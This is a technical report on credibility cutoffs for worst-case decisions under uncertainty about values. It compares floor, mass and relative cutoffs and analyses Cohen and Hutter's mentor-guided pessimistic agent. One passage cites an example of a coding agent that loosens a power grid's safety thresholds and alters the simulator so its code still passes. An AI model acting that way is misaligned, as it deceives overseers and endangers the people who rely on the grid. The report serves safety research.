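# Credibility cutoffs and improbable catastrophic value hypotheses

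## Choosing for the worst case when values are uncertain

A credibility cutoff is the probability below which an agent may ignore an account of value when making a decision. An agent needs one when it is unsure what is good or bad and protects itself by choosing the action whose worst result is least bad, because the worst result depends on which accounts it considers. With a high cutoff, the agent disregards unlikely accounts on which its plan would be a disaster, while with a low one, a single far-fetched account can determine everything it does. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about when a reasonable person may ignore a very small probability, and people who design AI systems face the same question when they choose a numerical cutoff.

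### The trouble with a single objective

Designers usually give an AI system one objective, a function that scores results, and the system searches for the highest score. The function is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores when we care about education or counting steps when we care about health. A proxy that is good enough for ordinary purposes may fail badly when a capable system maximizes it.

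*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value letting both trains run straight at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent whose table of values matches theirs except for a 1.0 for the crash is right about three of the four states, but it will crash the trains because it rates that state highest. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, every error rate that permits even one wrong entry also permits a table that leads the agent to the worst state. They show only that such a table is possible, and do not estimate how often training would produce one.

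The error can also be an ordinary one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth -1, and a goal worth a large amount M. After each visit to the goal, the agent returns to the common state and waits there a long time. Suppose the written objective gives the stepping stone a little credit for leading to the goal, such as M/20. If M is 1,000 and the wait is a hundred steps, an agent that keeps travelling to the goal collects about 10 points per step on the written objective, while one that stays on the stepping stone collects 50. An agent maximizing the written objective therefore stays on the stepping stone and loses 1 point per step by the true measure, which is the worst average possible in this world.

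The same three authors have since given the fullest current statement of the worry. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes and take no account of the actions that led to them. Their yardstick for catastrophe uses two ignorant agents. One knows nothing of its surroundings or of what people want, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The other knows its surroundings thoroughly and pursues an objective unrelated to anything people want. The first is useless but harmless, and the second remakes the world to suit an arbitrary function. Performance is catastrophic when it drops below a threshold between these two levels. For a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold, they prove, the objective must carry at least this much information about what the designer really wants:

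bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable exact outcome if it aimed for it, and D measures how far the threshold lies above what the unrelated objective yields. Hardly any exact outcome is attainable, so p is tiny and the bound is enormous. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that follow a worrying sensor reading, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

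The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the true reward of each outcome is independent of the others, so knowing that one outcome is terrible gives no information about similar ones. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but still not at all between them. Human values are surely more regular than that, so the bound seems better read as a description of a mechanism than as an estimate of risk. Marklund and colleagues suggest either limiting the agent's capability, which also makes it less useful, or letting it keep learning what people want instead of fixing the objective at the start.

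Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, reject the single function for a different reason. In their driving example, model A imitates human drivers slightly better than model B on wide, empty roads but handles rare hazards worse. Because hazards are rare, A still gets the better average score. They propose many separate requirements, each with its own data and pass mark, so that extra skill on empty roads cannot offset a collision. These requirements all apply at once, whereas the hypotheses below are rivals, and the agent does not know which is right.

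### Value hypotheses and credence

A value hypothesis is one possible account of what is good or bad, expressed as a score for each outcome or action. The agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability it gives to that hypothesis, and the posterior is its credence after seeing the evidence. To calculate the posterior with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its earlier credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

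A designer's instructions are evidence about values, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the written objective to infer the intended one. In the paper's toy world, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target by dirt paths and keeping off the grass. She forgets about lava, which the training maps do not contain. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior over intended objectives does not rule out any of them. A robot that takes the written objective literally may drive across the lava, while one that samples objectives from the posterior and plans for the worst of them goes around.

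In assistance games, a person and a machine act together but only the person knows the goal, so the machine uses the person's actions as evidence about it. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) starts out uncertain about the shared reward and plans under that uncertainty. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) updates a posterior over candidate goals after each human action.

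Some formal work does not separate uncertainty about values from uncertainty about facts. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a world-model as a function from the history so far and the next action to joint probabilities for the next observation and reward. Each hypothesis therefore covers both what will happen and how good it will be. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, likewise include doubts about what counts as harm in the same posterior as doubts about how the world works. The distinction hardly matters for a cutoff, because in either case the agent has a list of hypotheses, a credence for each, and a score for every action under each hypothesis.

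### Averaging and the worst-case rule

Given such a list, the most familiar procedure is to average by credence. For each action, the agent multiplies the score on each hypothesis by its credence in that hypothesis and adds the products, then takes the action with the highest sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with the mean of all the reward functions, so the agent is again maximizing a single objective. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), several earlier methods worked out a posterior over rewards and then planned with either the average or the single most probable reward.

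The worst-case rule, also called maximin, chooses the action whose lowest score across the admitted set is highest. The admitted set contains the hypotheses that pass the credibility cutoff. In symbols, if Uᵢ(a) is the score of action a on hypothesis i, the agent chooses the a that maximizes

min Uᵢ(a), with i ranging over the admitted set.

Bengio and colleagues explain the appeal of such a rule by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, which goes wrong when the right member is in the minority. If the agent instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot be higher. The same reasoning applies to scores. If the admitted set contains the true hypothesis, the chosen action's true score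 is at least as high as its worst score in that set. Neither bound is guaranteed if the true hypothesis is missing.

Averaging and the worst case are two ends of one scale. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show this for reward models, the learned functions that score a chatbot's responses during training. They combine the scores r of several models into

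−t · log(average of exp(−r/t)).

When t is very large, the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as t shrinks towards 0 the result approaches the minimum. Hahami and colleagues imagine ten models, eight of which rate a suspect response highly while two flag it. If the eight scores are 1 and the two are −1, the mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1, and the formula gives about 0.18 at t = 1. As they note, the minimum discards everything except the lowest value, so it is the same whether two models object or nine. It also discards credence. Under the worst-case rule, a hypothesis with credence 0.9 and one with credence 0.000001 count equally once both are in the admitted set, and credence can make a difference only by keeping a hypothesis out.

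### Three actions and four hypotheses

The running example is an agent that can carry out an ambitious plan (Bold), carry out a limited version of it (Modest), or leave things as they are (Nothing). The agent has four value hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Bold | Modest | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.90 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| H2 | 0.099 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| H3 | 0.000999 | −100,000 | 5 | 0 |
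| H4 | 0.000001 | 1 | −100,000,000 | 0 |

H1 and H2 together hold 99.9 per cent of the credence and rank the actions the same way. H3, the grave-harm hypothesis, is unlikely, but if it is true, the attractive action is a catastrophe. H4, the far-fetched hypothesis, differs from H3 only in having a much lower credence and a much larger loss.

The worst-case choice changes each time another hypothesis enters the admitted set.

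| Admitted set | Worst for Bold | Worst for Modest | Worst for Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 8 | 5 | 0 | Bold |
| H1, H2, H3 | −100,000 | 5 | 0 | Modest |
| H1, H2, H3, H4 | −100,000 | −100,000,000 | 0 | Nothing |

H4 still determines the choice when the agent averages over all four hypotheses. For Bold, the sum is 9 + 0.792 − 99.9, plus a negligible amount from H4, or about −90.1. For Modest, it is 5.4 + 0.495 + 0.005 − 100, or about −94.1. The Nothing option scores 0, so it again ranks highest.

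Whether the two procedures agree depends on the numbers, though. If the credence in H4 is cut to a hundredth of its value, the average for Modest rises to about 4.9 and averaging selects Modest, while the worst-case rule still selects Nothing as long as H4 is in the set. Averaging can have the opposite fault. If Bold loses 1,000 on H3 instead of 100,000, its average over all four hypotheses is about 8.8 and averaging selects it, even though H3 may be true and a loss of 1,000 is a hundred times the most Bold could gain.

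*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* addresses this second fault (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it). It argues that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong objectives is itself a slightly wrong objective. The weight on the true objective only sets how much the others must gain to offset a loss on it, so a strong optimizer will sacrifice it completely if the others gain enough. In the worst case, the true objective needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any influence. A reply beneath the essay limits this claim to objectives that are roughly linear in resources. If the true objective assigns steep losses when something vital is missing, those losses also weigh heavily in the average. The table supports the reply at a score of −100,000 and the essay at −1,000. Averaging protects against an unlikely harm only when someone has given that harm an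 enormous score, and enormous scores are also what give H4 its influence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that worst-case planning, unlike averaging, is sensitive to where the zero is set on each hypothesis. Nothing scores 0 on every hypothesis in the example, so it wins unless another action beats it on all of them. Suppose 200,000,000 is added to all three scores on H4. H4 still ranks the actions in the same order, and averaging still selects Nothing, since every sum rises by 200. But the lowest score for Modest is now 5, on H2 and H3, so the worst-case rule selects Modest. The example therefore needs a common reference point, and it measures gains and losses on every hypothesis relative to what happens if the agent does nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this convention among others, and it has the merit that a very uncertain agent stays where it is. In their trials,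 however, the average conditions of training worked best as the reference point.

### Two demands on a cutoff

A designer who worries about H3 wants protection against rare, grave harms. If an unlikely hypothesis is true and implies that an attractive action would be a catastrophe, the agent should not take that action. In the example, H3 must therefore be in the admitted set, even though the agent is more than 99.9 per cent sure that H3 is false.

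The same designer wants the agent to resist domination, which occurs when one hypothesis determines the choice regardless of the others and however low its credence, as H4 does in the last row. An agent open to domination may be safe in a sense, but it is of little use. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that maximin generally produces conservative policies, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Inaction can also do harm. Doing nothing scores 0 on every hypothesis here because the example measures the other options against it, but an agent whose task is to keep a hospital's power on has no such neutral option.

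A cutoff that admits H3 and excludes H4 meets both demands, and the agent then chooses Modest. Any minimum credence between 0.000001 and 0.000999 will do this. But such a cutoff exists only because the agent happens to find the grave-harm hypothesis (H3) more credible than the far-fetched one (H4), here by a factor of about a thousand. If the two credences were swapped, any cutoff that admitted H3 would also admit H4.

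## Three ways to draw the line

Researchers have used three main kinds of credibility cutoff: a floor, a mass cutoff and a relative cutoff. With each of them, the agent ranks its hypotheses by credence and admits them from the top down, so the only difference is where it stops. Let w₁ be the highest credence, w₂ the next highest and so on, and let Sₙ be the running total of the first n. For the running example, the numbers are:

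| Hypothesis | Credence wₙ | Running total Sₙ | wₙ / Sₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| H2 | 0.099 | 0.999 | 0.0991 |
| H3 | 0.000999 | 0.999999 | 0.000999 |
| H4 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |

### The floor

A floor is a minimum credence t. The agent admits hypothesis n if

wₙ ≥ t.

With a floor of 0.01, the agent considers only H1 and H2 and chooses Bold. With a floor of 0.0001, the agent also considers H3 and chooses Modest. With a floor of 0.0000001, the agent considers all four hypotheses and chooses Nothing.

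Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, sets a credence floor for an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor. The agent starts with equal credence in N hypotheses about its surroundings and the advisor's habits, and drops any hypothesis whose credence falls below the floor. It acts for itself only if, on every surviving hypothesis, the advisor might take the same action. A single surviving hypothesis can therefore block an action, so dropping improbable ones lets the agent take calculated risks. The floor has to be lower than 1/N. Some hypothesis always has a credence of at least 1/N, so at least one survives such a floor, whereas a higher floor could remove them all and leave the agent dividing by zero when it rescales its credences.

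Kosoy shows that the chance of this agent ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most t(N − 1). With 1,000 hypotheses and a floor of 0.0001, that is just under 10 per cent. With 10,000 hypotheses, the floor must be ten times lower to give about the same assurance, so we can't judge a floor without knowing the number of hypotheses. Once the agent drops a hypothesis such as H3, no later evidence can bring it back, because Bayes' rule can't raise a credence of zero. The published versions of the other two cutoffs avoid this by keeping every credence and recomputing the admitted set at each step.

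### The mass cutoff

Cohen and Hutter set a target β for the total credence of the admitted set. The agent admits the first k hypotheses, where k is the smallest number for which

Sₖ > β.

Their illustration is β = 0.95, which they call "95% pessimistic". In the running example, H1 alone has 0.90, which is below β. Adding H2 brings the total to 0.999 and completes the set without H3. The agent therefore chooses Bold and has no protection against H3, even though it is "95% pessimistic".

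At β = 0.9995, the 0.999 held by H1 and H2 is less than β, so the agent includes H3 and chooses Modest. At β = 0.9999995, even the 0.999999 held by the top three is less than β, so the agent also includes H4 and chooses Nothing. The agent chooses Modest for any β that is at least 0.999 and below 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns values of β close to 1, which here has to mean at least 0.999.

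We can also read the rule from the bottom of the ranking. A hypothesis enters when it and everything ranked below it have a total credence of at least 1 − β. At β = 0.9995, the hypotheses the agent leaves out must total less than 0.0005. H3 and H4 total 0.001, so the agent cannot leave out both and must include H3. Whether H3 enters therefore depends partly on the credence of less credible hypotheses, which leads to odd results later in this report.

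The ranking is essential to the definition. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025), a paper on the control of physical systems, defines a credible model set as any set that holds at least a given share of the posterior. At a share of 95 per cent, H1 and H2 form such a set, but so do the top three hypotheses and all four. The worst-case rule selects Bold for the first set, Modest for the second and Nothing for the third. Cohen and Hutter's rule avoids this ambiguity by taking the fewest hypotheses needed from the top of the ranking, except when credences tie and the order is arbitrary.

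### The relative cutoff

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compare each hypothesis with those ranked above it, and Bengio and colleagues use the same rule for their bounds on harm. The agent admits hypothesis n if

wₙ ≥ α · Sₙ,

so that its credence is at least a share α of the running total, itself included. The last column of the table gives these shares. The top hypothesis always has a share of 1 and always passes, and at α = 1 it is the only one that does. The shares shrink further down the list, because the credences never rise and the running total keeps growing. H2 enters once α is down to 0.0991, H3 at about 0.001 (strictly, 0.000999) and H4 at 0.000001. Between the last two values the agent chooses Modest.

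Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the starting credence of the true hypothesis, which the designer has to estimate. Their toy example is a program that learns to recommend restaurants by imitating an employee of a travel agency. It has about half a million candidate models of her and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. The program makes each recommendation with the lowest probability that any admitted model assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks her instead. In one case after 1,000 steps, the true model assigned a recommendation a probability of 0.22, but the program used 0.11 because a rival model with a credence of about one in four million assigned it that probability.

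An older family of methods compares each model with the single best one. Fan, Pan and McCormick (2026) describe two examples in *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs*. Occam's window keeps models that are not decisively inferior to the most probable one, and the Rashomon set keeps all models within a chosen tolerance of it. The relative cutoff instead compares each model with the running total, so entry gets harder as the list grows.

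### What each cutoff can leave out

In the running example, a designer can find settings at which the three cutoffs admit exactly the same hypotheses, but they admit different ones when credence is spread thinly. Suppose an agent has a million hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.000001. A floor of 0.0001 admits none of them, so the worst-case rule has no hypotheses to apply to. A mass cutoff of 0.95 admits 950,001. A relative cutoff of 0.001 admits exactly 1,000, because the thousandth hypothesis holds a thousandth of the running total and the next holds less. This leaves out 99.9 per cent of the credence, and because all the hypotheses tie, an arbitrary ordering determines which 1,000 are admitted. Comparing each hypothesis with the most credible one instead would admit all million.

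The mass cutoff is thus the only one of the three that limits the total credence left out, which is always less than 1 − β. The number of hypotheses it requires the agent to consider is always finite but has no fixed limit. A floor admits at most 1/t hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues argue that the relative cutoff also admits only finitely many. Each hypothesis admitted after the first makes up at least a share α of the new running total, so it multiplies the old total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at w₁ and cannot exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. If the top hypothesis has a credence of 0.9 and α is 0.001, the agent can admit at most 106 hypotheses. Finding them may still be hard, and Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior.

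A limit on the credence left out guarantees a small change in the average only if the range of scores is also limited. Li, Nguyen and Lu (2026) show in *Regional summaries of Bayesian model uncertainty* that when an analyst drops some models and rescales the rest, the average changes by at most the share of credence dropped multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, dropping a millionth of the credence changes the average by at most a millionth. In the running example, H4 contains a loss of 100,000,000, so dropping it raises the average for Modest from about −94.1 to about 5.9, which is nearly the largest change the bound allows. Fan and colleagues similarly object that truncation neglects everything outside the Rashomon set and so understates uncertainty. They use the set only as a starting point for sampling from the full range of models.

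### Dividing a hypothesis

H3 could be split into many more specific hypotheses, each with its own account of what Bold would destroy. Suppose the agent replaces H3 with 1,000 such variants, each with a credence of 0.000000999 and the same scores as H3. This changes the list of hypotheses but not how worried the agent is about Bold.

| Cutoff | H3 as one hypothesis | H3 as 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
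| Floor, t = 0.0001 | H1, H2, H3: Modest | H1, H2: Bold |
| Mass, β = 0.9995 | H1, H2, H3: Modest | H1, H2, H4, 500 variants: Nothing |
| Relative, α = 0.0005 | H1, H2, H3: Modest | H1, H2: Bold |
| Relative, α = 0.000001 | All four: Nothing | H1, H2, H4: Bold |

The floor now excludes every variant, and the agent goes ahead with Bold. The mass cutoff produces the opposite error. H4, at 0.000001, now ranks just above each variant, so it enters third and brings the total to 0.999001. The agent must then admit 500 variants to pass 0.9995. With H4 admitted, the agent does nothing.

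The last row, where α is one in a million, gives the strangest result. This cutoff looks extremely cautious, and the agent does choose Nothing while H3 is a single hypothesis. Once H3 is divided into variants, they narrowly fail the cutoff and H4 narrowly passes. The admitted set then includes the far-fetched hypothesis that counts against Modest but none that counts against Bold. Bold scores at least 1 on every admitted hypothesis, so the agent chooses it, even though it is the action the agent has most reason to fear. A floor of 0.000001 gives the same result.

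Dividing a hypothesis that doesn't concern harm can also change the choice. Suppose H3 stays whole and the agent divides H1 into 1,000 variants of 0.0009 each. H3 now ranks above all of them, so at β = 0.95, where it was previously excluded, it enters second. The agent then switches from Bold to the more cautious Modest because it described its most probable hypothesis in more detail.

The same problem affects thresholds for ordinary risks. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry points out that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. If the threshold lies between those figures, whether we may ignore the risk depends on the unit of time. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses the example of driving, with a figure of one death per million car journeys of 500 miles. A driver who ignores any risk below one in a hundred million will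 wear a seatbelt if she considers the whole journey, but not if she decides again at each mile. The essay argues that she should choose a policy based on her total risk, which is about 1 in 100 over a lifetime of driving.

Adding up works for the driver because a lifetime is a natural total. The natural total for hypotheses about value is less clear. If the agent adds up its credences in all of them, it gets 1, and the cutoff excludes nothing. There is also no obvious smallest unit. Cohen and colleagues consider treating every computer program of a certain kind as a hypothesis, with more credence for shorter programs. They note that the programs' relative lengths depend on the programming language, and that there is no clear standard for choosing one.

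Averaging by credence avoids this problem because the contributions of the 1,000 variants add up to exactly what H3 contributed. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to averaging in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent treats a very large loss as possible and averages over all its models, so it needs no admitted set, but the designer must choose the size of that loss.

### Merging similar hypotheses first

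One reply is that the agent should merge similar hypotheses before it applies the cutoff, which seems right for exact duplicates. If two hypotheses give every action the same score, the worst-case rule treats them the same, so the agent loses nothing by adding their credences. It should still keep them separate when it updates on evidence, because they may make different predictions, and combine them only when it applies the cutoff. The 1,000 variants of H3 then count as one hypothesis with a credence of 0.000999, and the agent again chooses Modest. The published rule does not include this step. Where their paper uses the relative cutoff, Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow the same theory to appear more than once, with each copy ranked separately.

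Exact duplicates are the easy case, though. If one variant puts the loss from Bold at 99,000 and another at 101,000, the agent needs a standard of similarity.

One possibility is to merge hypotheses that recommend the same action. But H1, H2 and H4 all rank Bold first, so H4 would join a group with 99.9 per cent of the credence and pass any reasonable cutoff. Requiring the same complete ranking of actions would separate H4, which ranks Modest last, from H1 and H2, which do not. But a ranking ignores the size of a loss. A plausible hypothesis on which Bold loses 1 point would merge with an improbable one on which it loses a trillion, and the improbable one would pass the cutoff because of the plausible one's credence. The groups would also change whenever a new action became available.

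*Some thoughts on fanaticism* identifies the same problem with merging the possible outcomes of a gamble. In its example, the threshold is one in a million, and the gamble offers ten million units of value with a probability of one in 1.5 million and a single unit with the same probability. Neither prize passes alone, but merging them gives a 1.3-in-a-million chance of about five million units, which passes even though nearly all the value comes from a prize that the threshold was supposed to exclude. Merging H3 and H4 as "hypotheses on which something terrible happens" would have the same effect, because the pair has a credence of 0.001 and passes a floor of 0.0001. If the agent averages their scores by credence, Modest loses about 99,995 and Bold about 99,900, so the agent chooses Nothing.

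The essay's remedy is to merge payoffs only if they are within some tolerance, such as a factor of ten, of each other. This fixes the problem, but the tolerance is another number to choose, and it does not determine the groups. Suppose there are three variants of H3, on which Bold loses 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. The middle loss is within a factor of ten of both others, but they are not within a factor of ten of each other, so the grouping depends on where the agent starts. The essay also acknowledges that the remedy fails when there are two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two of them may merge and each is below the threshold, so the agent ignores every possible outcome.

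Statisticians face the same question and generally leave it to the analyst. Li and colleagues consider ten pairs of interchangeable variables. The rule "use one variable from each pair" produces 1,024 possible models. They treat these models as one region, add up the credence inside it, and apply the mass target to regions instead of models. This can greatly shorten the list an analyst has to keep. If the 1,024 models have equal weight and together hold all the credence, Li and colleagues' theorem implies that an analyst who lists models one by one needs at least 973 to keep 95 per cent of it. But the analyst supplies the regions, and Li and colleagues say that changing the family of permitted summaries changes the problem. In Fan and colleagues' method, the distance between two models also depends on the context. It might be the number of variables on which they differ, or the number of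 steps needed to turn one tree into another.

In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a near-copy of a candidate does not change the winner. A credibility cutoff lacks this property. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard way of learning a reward function from human comparisons, which is used to train chatbots, lacks a version of it too. Extra copies of an answer gain influence through their number, so the paper gives less weight to answers that resemble others. A cutoff has nearly the reverse problem, because the variants of a hypothesis share a fixed amount of credence and can each fall below the cutoff if there are many of them. The repair would be to add the variants' credences together, but this would still require a measure of distance between hypotheses. Procaccia and colleagues say that the right measure depends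 on what is being compared, and for written answers they suggest the distance between numerical representations of the texts. There is no equally natural choice for theories of what matters.

Similarity might matter less if the agent grouped hypotheses by what they imply about each action. For each action, it could add up the credence of every hypothesis on which that action loses at least some amount L, and take the danger into account if the total exceeds a floor. If L is 1,000, Bold's total is 0.000999, whether H3 is listed as one hypothesis or 1,000, and Modest's is 0.000001. With a floor of 0.0001, the agent rules out Bold and accepts Modest, however the hypotheses are divided.

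The designer now has to choose L, and there is no longer a single admitted set, because a hypothesis can count against one action and not another. The method also adds up the credences of unrelated hypotheses. Two hundred hypotheses, each as improbable as H4 and each counting against Modest for a different reason, would have a combined credence of 0.0002 and would rule Modest out. This is reasonable if the cutoff is meant to limit the chance of disaster, since that chance is 1 in 5,000, but not if it is meant to consider only accounts of value that are credible enough individually.

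## What it takes to keep a rare grave harm in view

The credences in the running example are fixed, but a real agent revises them after every observation. A grave-harm hypothesis that passes the cutoff today may fail it next year, just before the agent has the chance to do the harm. To protect the agent for its whole life, the cutoff must be loose enough to keep the hypothesis in the admitted set through a run of misleading evidence. Cohen and Hutter calculate how loose the mass cutoff must be, and it is far looser than a figure like 95 per cent.

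### An agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and tries to maximise its total reward, with early rewards counting more than late ones. After applying the mass cutoff to its world-models, it looks for the policy, or complete plan of action, with the highest worst-case expected reward across the admitted models. Cohen and Hutter call this worst-case reward the pessimistic value.

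A worst-case agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, in proportion to its credence in them, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were right. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the pessimistic value is 0, meaning that every policy earns no reward on at least one admitted model.

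Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β below 1, this agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards 0. They assume that the true models are among its hypotheses and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

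### Why the alarm stays in the set

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the agent shutting off a city's water. Nobody has to define E for the agent. Let w be the agent's starting credence in the true world-model. The agent's hypotheses also include an alarm for E, a model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The agent's starting credence in the alarm is some fraction c of w.

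1. Until E happens, the alarm and the true model give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule multiplies both credences by the same factor, so the alarm always keeps the fraction c of the true model's credence.
2. The mass cutoff leaves out less than 1 − β of the credence in total. If the alarm's credence is above 1 − β, the alarm must be in the admitted set.
3. While the alarm is in the set, any policy that causes E at the next step has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a higher value, the agent prefers it, and if none does, the mentor chooses. In both cases the agent does not cause E.
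4. The agent can therefore cause E only if its credence in the true model falls to (1 − β)/c or lower.

Bad luck can lower an agent's credence in the true model, but the probability of a large drop is limited. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.5 to a coin being fair, which it is, and 0.5 to the coin landing heads 80 per cent of the time. After one toss, its credence in the truth is 0.385 if the coin lands heads and 0.714 if it lands tails. The reciprocal of that credence starts at 2 and becomes 2.6 after heads or 1.4 after tails, so on average it is still 2. In general, the reciprocal of the credence in the truth never rises on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a supermartingale.

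Bengio and colleagues use the same step and compare this quantity to the price of a share that an investor cannot expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting level, she could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that level. The agent's credence in the truth therefore has at most a one in twenty chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its starting value, however long the agent runs.

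For the agent to cause E, its credence in the true model has to fall from w to (1 − β)/c, so

probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

The product c·w is the alarm's starting credence, so the designer must set 1 − β no higher than that credence multiplied by the risk she will accept.

In the running example, suppose H1 is true and H3 is its alarm, making the same predictions as H1 until the agent carries out Bold. H3's credence is 0.000999. At β = 0.9995, where the agent chooses Modest, the theorem therefore limits the lifetime risk only to about 50 per cent. Limiting it to 5 per cent requires a β of about 0.99995, which still excludes H4 at the start.

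Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only an action that directly causes E for the first time, and it doesn't cover the mentor's actions. Taking an action that will probably lead to E later is itself an event, so it can have its own alarm. But the theorem requires the agent's hypotheses to include each alarm, and recognizing such an event may take more computation than those hypotheses allow.

### How low the cutoff has to be

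Suppose a description of the alarm is 20 bits longer than that of the true model, and each extra bit halves the starting credence. Then c is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If w is 0.01 and the designer accepts a 5 per cent risk, 1 − β must be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so β must be about 0.9999999995. At β = 0.95, the formula's lower bound on the probability of safety is about minus five million, so it guarantees nothing.

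| Extra bits in the alarm | c | 1 − β if w = 0.01 | 1 − β if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.9 × 10⁻³⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻³² |

Cohen and Hutter say that a small w is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor can make all the decisions for a while, and the agent's credence in the truth after that period serves as w. Cohen and colleagues suggest the same for their imitation learner and explain when it works. If half the rival models confidently make a wrong prediction at the same step, credence in the truth nearly doubles, but if each rival is wrong only once, at a different step, it hardly rises.

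The last column of the table shows that a successful period of this kind might make the requirement 90 times easier to meet, but it would not change c. The alarm and the true model make the same predictions about everything until E happens, so we can't use safe experience to tell them apart.

To choose β, the designer needs a rough idea of how long a description of E would be in the agent's own language, though she does not need to define E herself. One of Cohen's examples of E is that everyone is probably about to be dead. It is hard to say whether describing this takes 20 bits or 2,000, and the table shows how much the difference matters.

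One setting covers many events at once, though. The agent is exposed only if its credence in the truth falls too far, and this is the same chance event for every alarm. With the values in the 20-bit row, the 5 per cent is therefore the total risk for all events whose alarms have a c of at least 2⁻²⁰.

### A safeguard made of false alarms

Real rewards in this set-up never fall to 0, so every alarm is false, even the alarm for a real catastrophe, after which the agent still receives a reward above 0. The agent avoids the catastrophe because it takes seriously a hypothesis that is wrong and that no evidence favours. If the designer tightens the cutoff to remove unfounded fears, she also removes the agent's protection against real catastrophes.

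Credence doesn't separate the useful alarms from the rest. The agent also has alarms for harmless events, such as sending its first email in Portuguese. An alarm's credence depends on how briefly the event can be described, not on how harmful it is. At 1 − β = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the agent may keep a 20-bit alarm about that email and drop a 30-bit alarm about a pandemic. Keeping the pandemic alarm would require 1 − β to be about a thousand times smaller.

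The mentor keeps the agent from avoiding everything new. If the mentor sends an email in Portuguese and a positive reward follows, the alarm hypothesis has assigned probability 0 to something that happened, so its credence drops to 0. The agent can then send such emails itself. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never does anything the mentor would never do approaches 1, as long as those actions are simple enough for its hypotheses to represent.

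This works only if an alarm predicts something the agent can observe, and a hypothesis about value may not. Suppose that, under H3, Bold causes suffering that leaves no trace in the agent's data. The mentor could then carry out Bold every day without lowering the agent's credence in H3.

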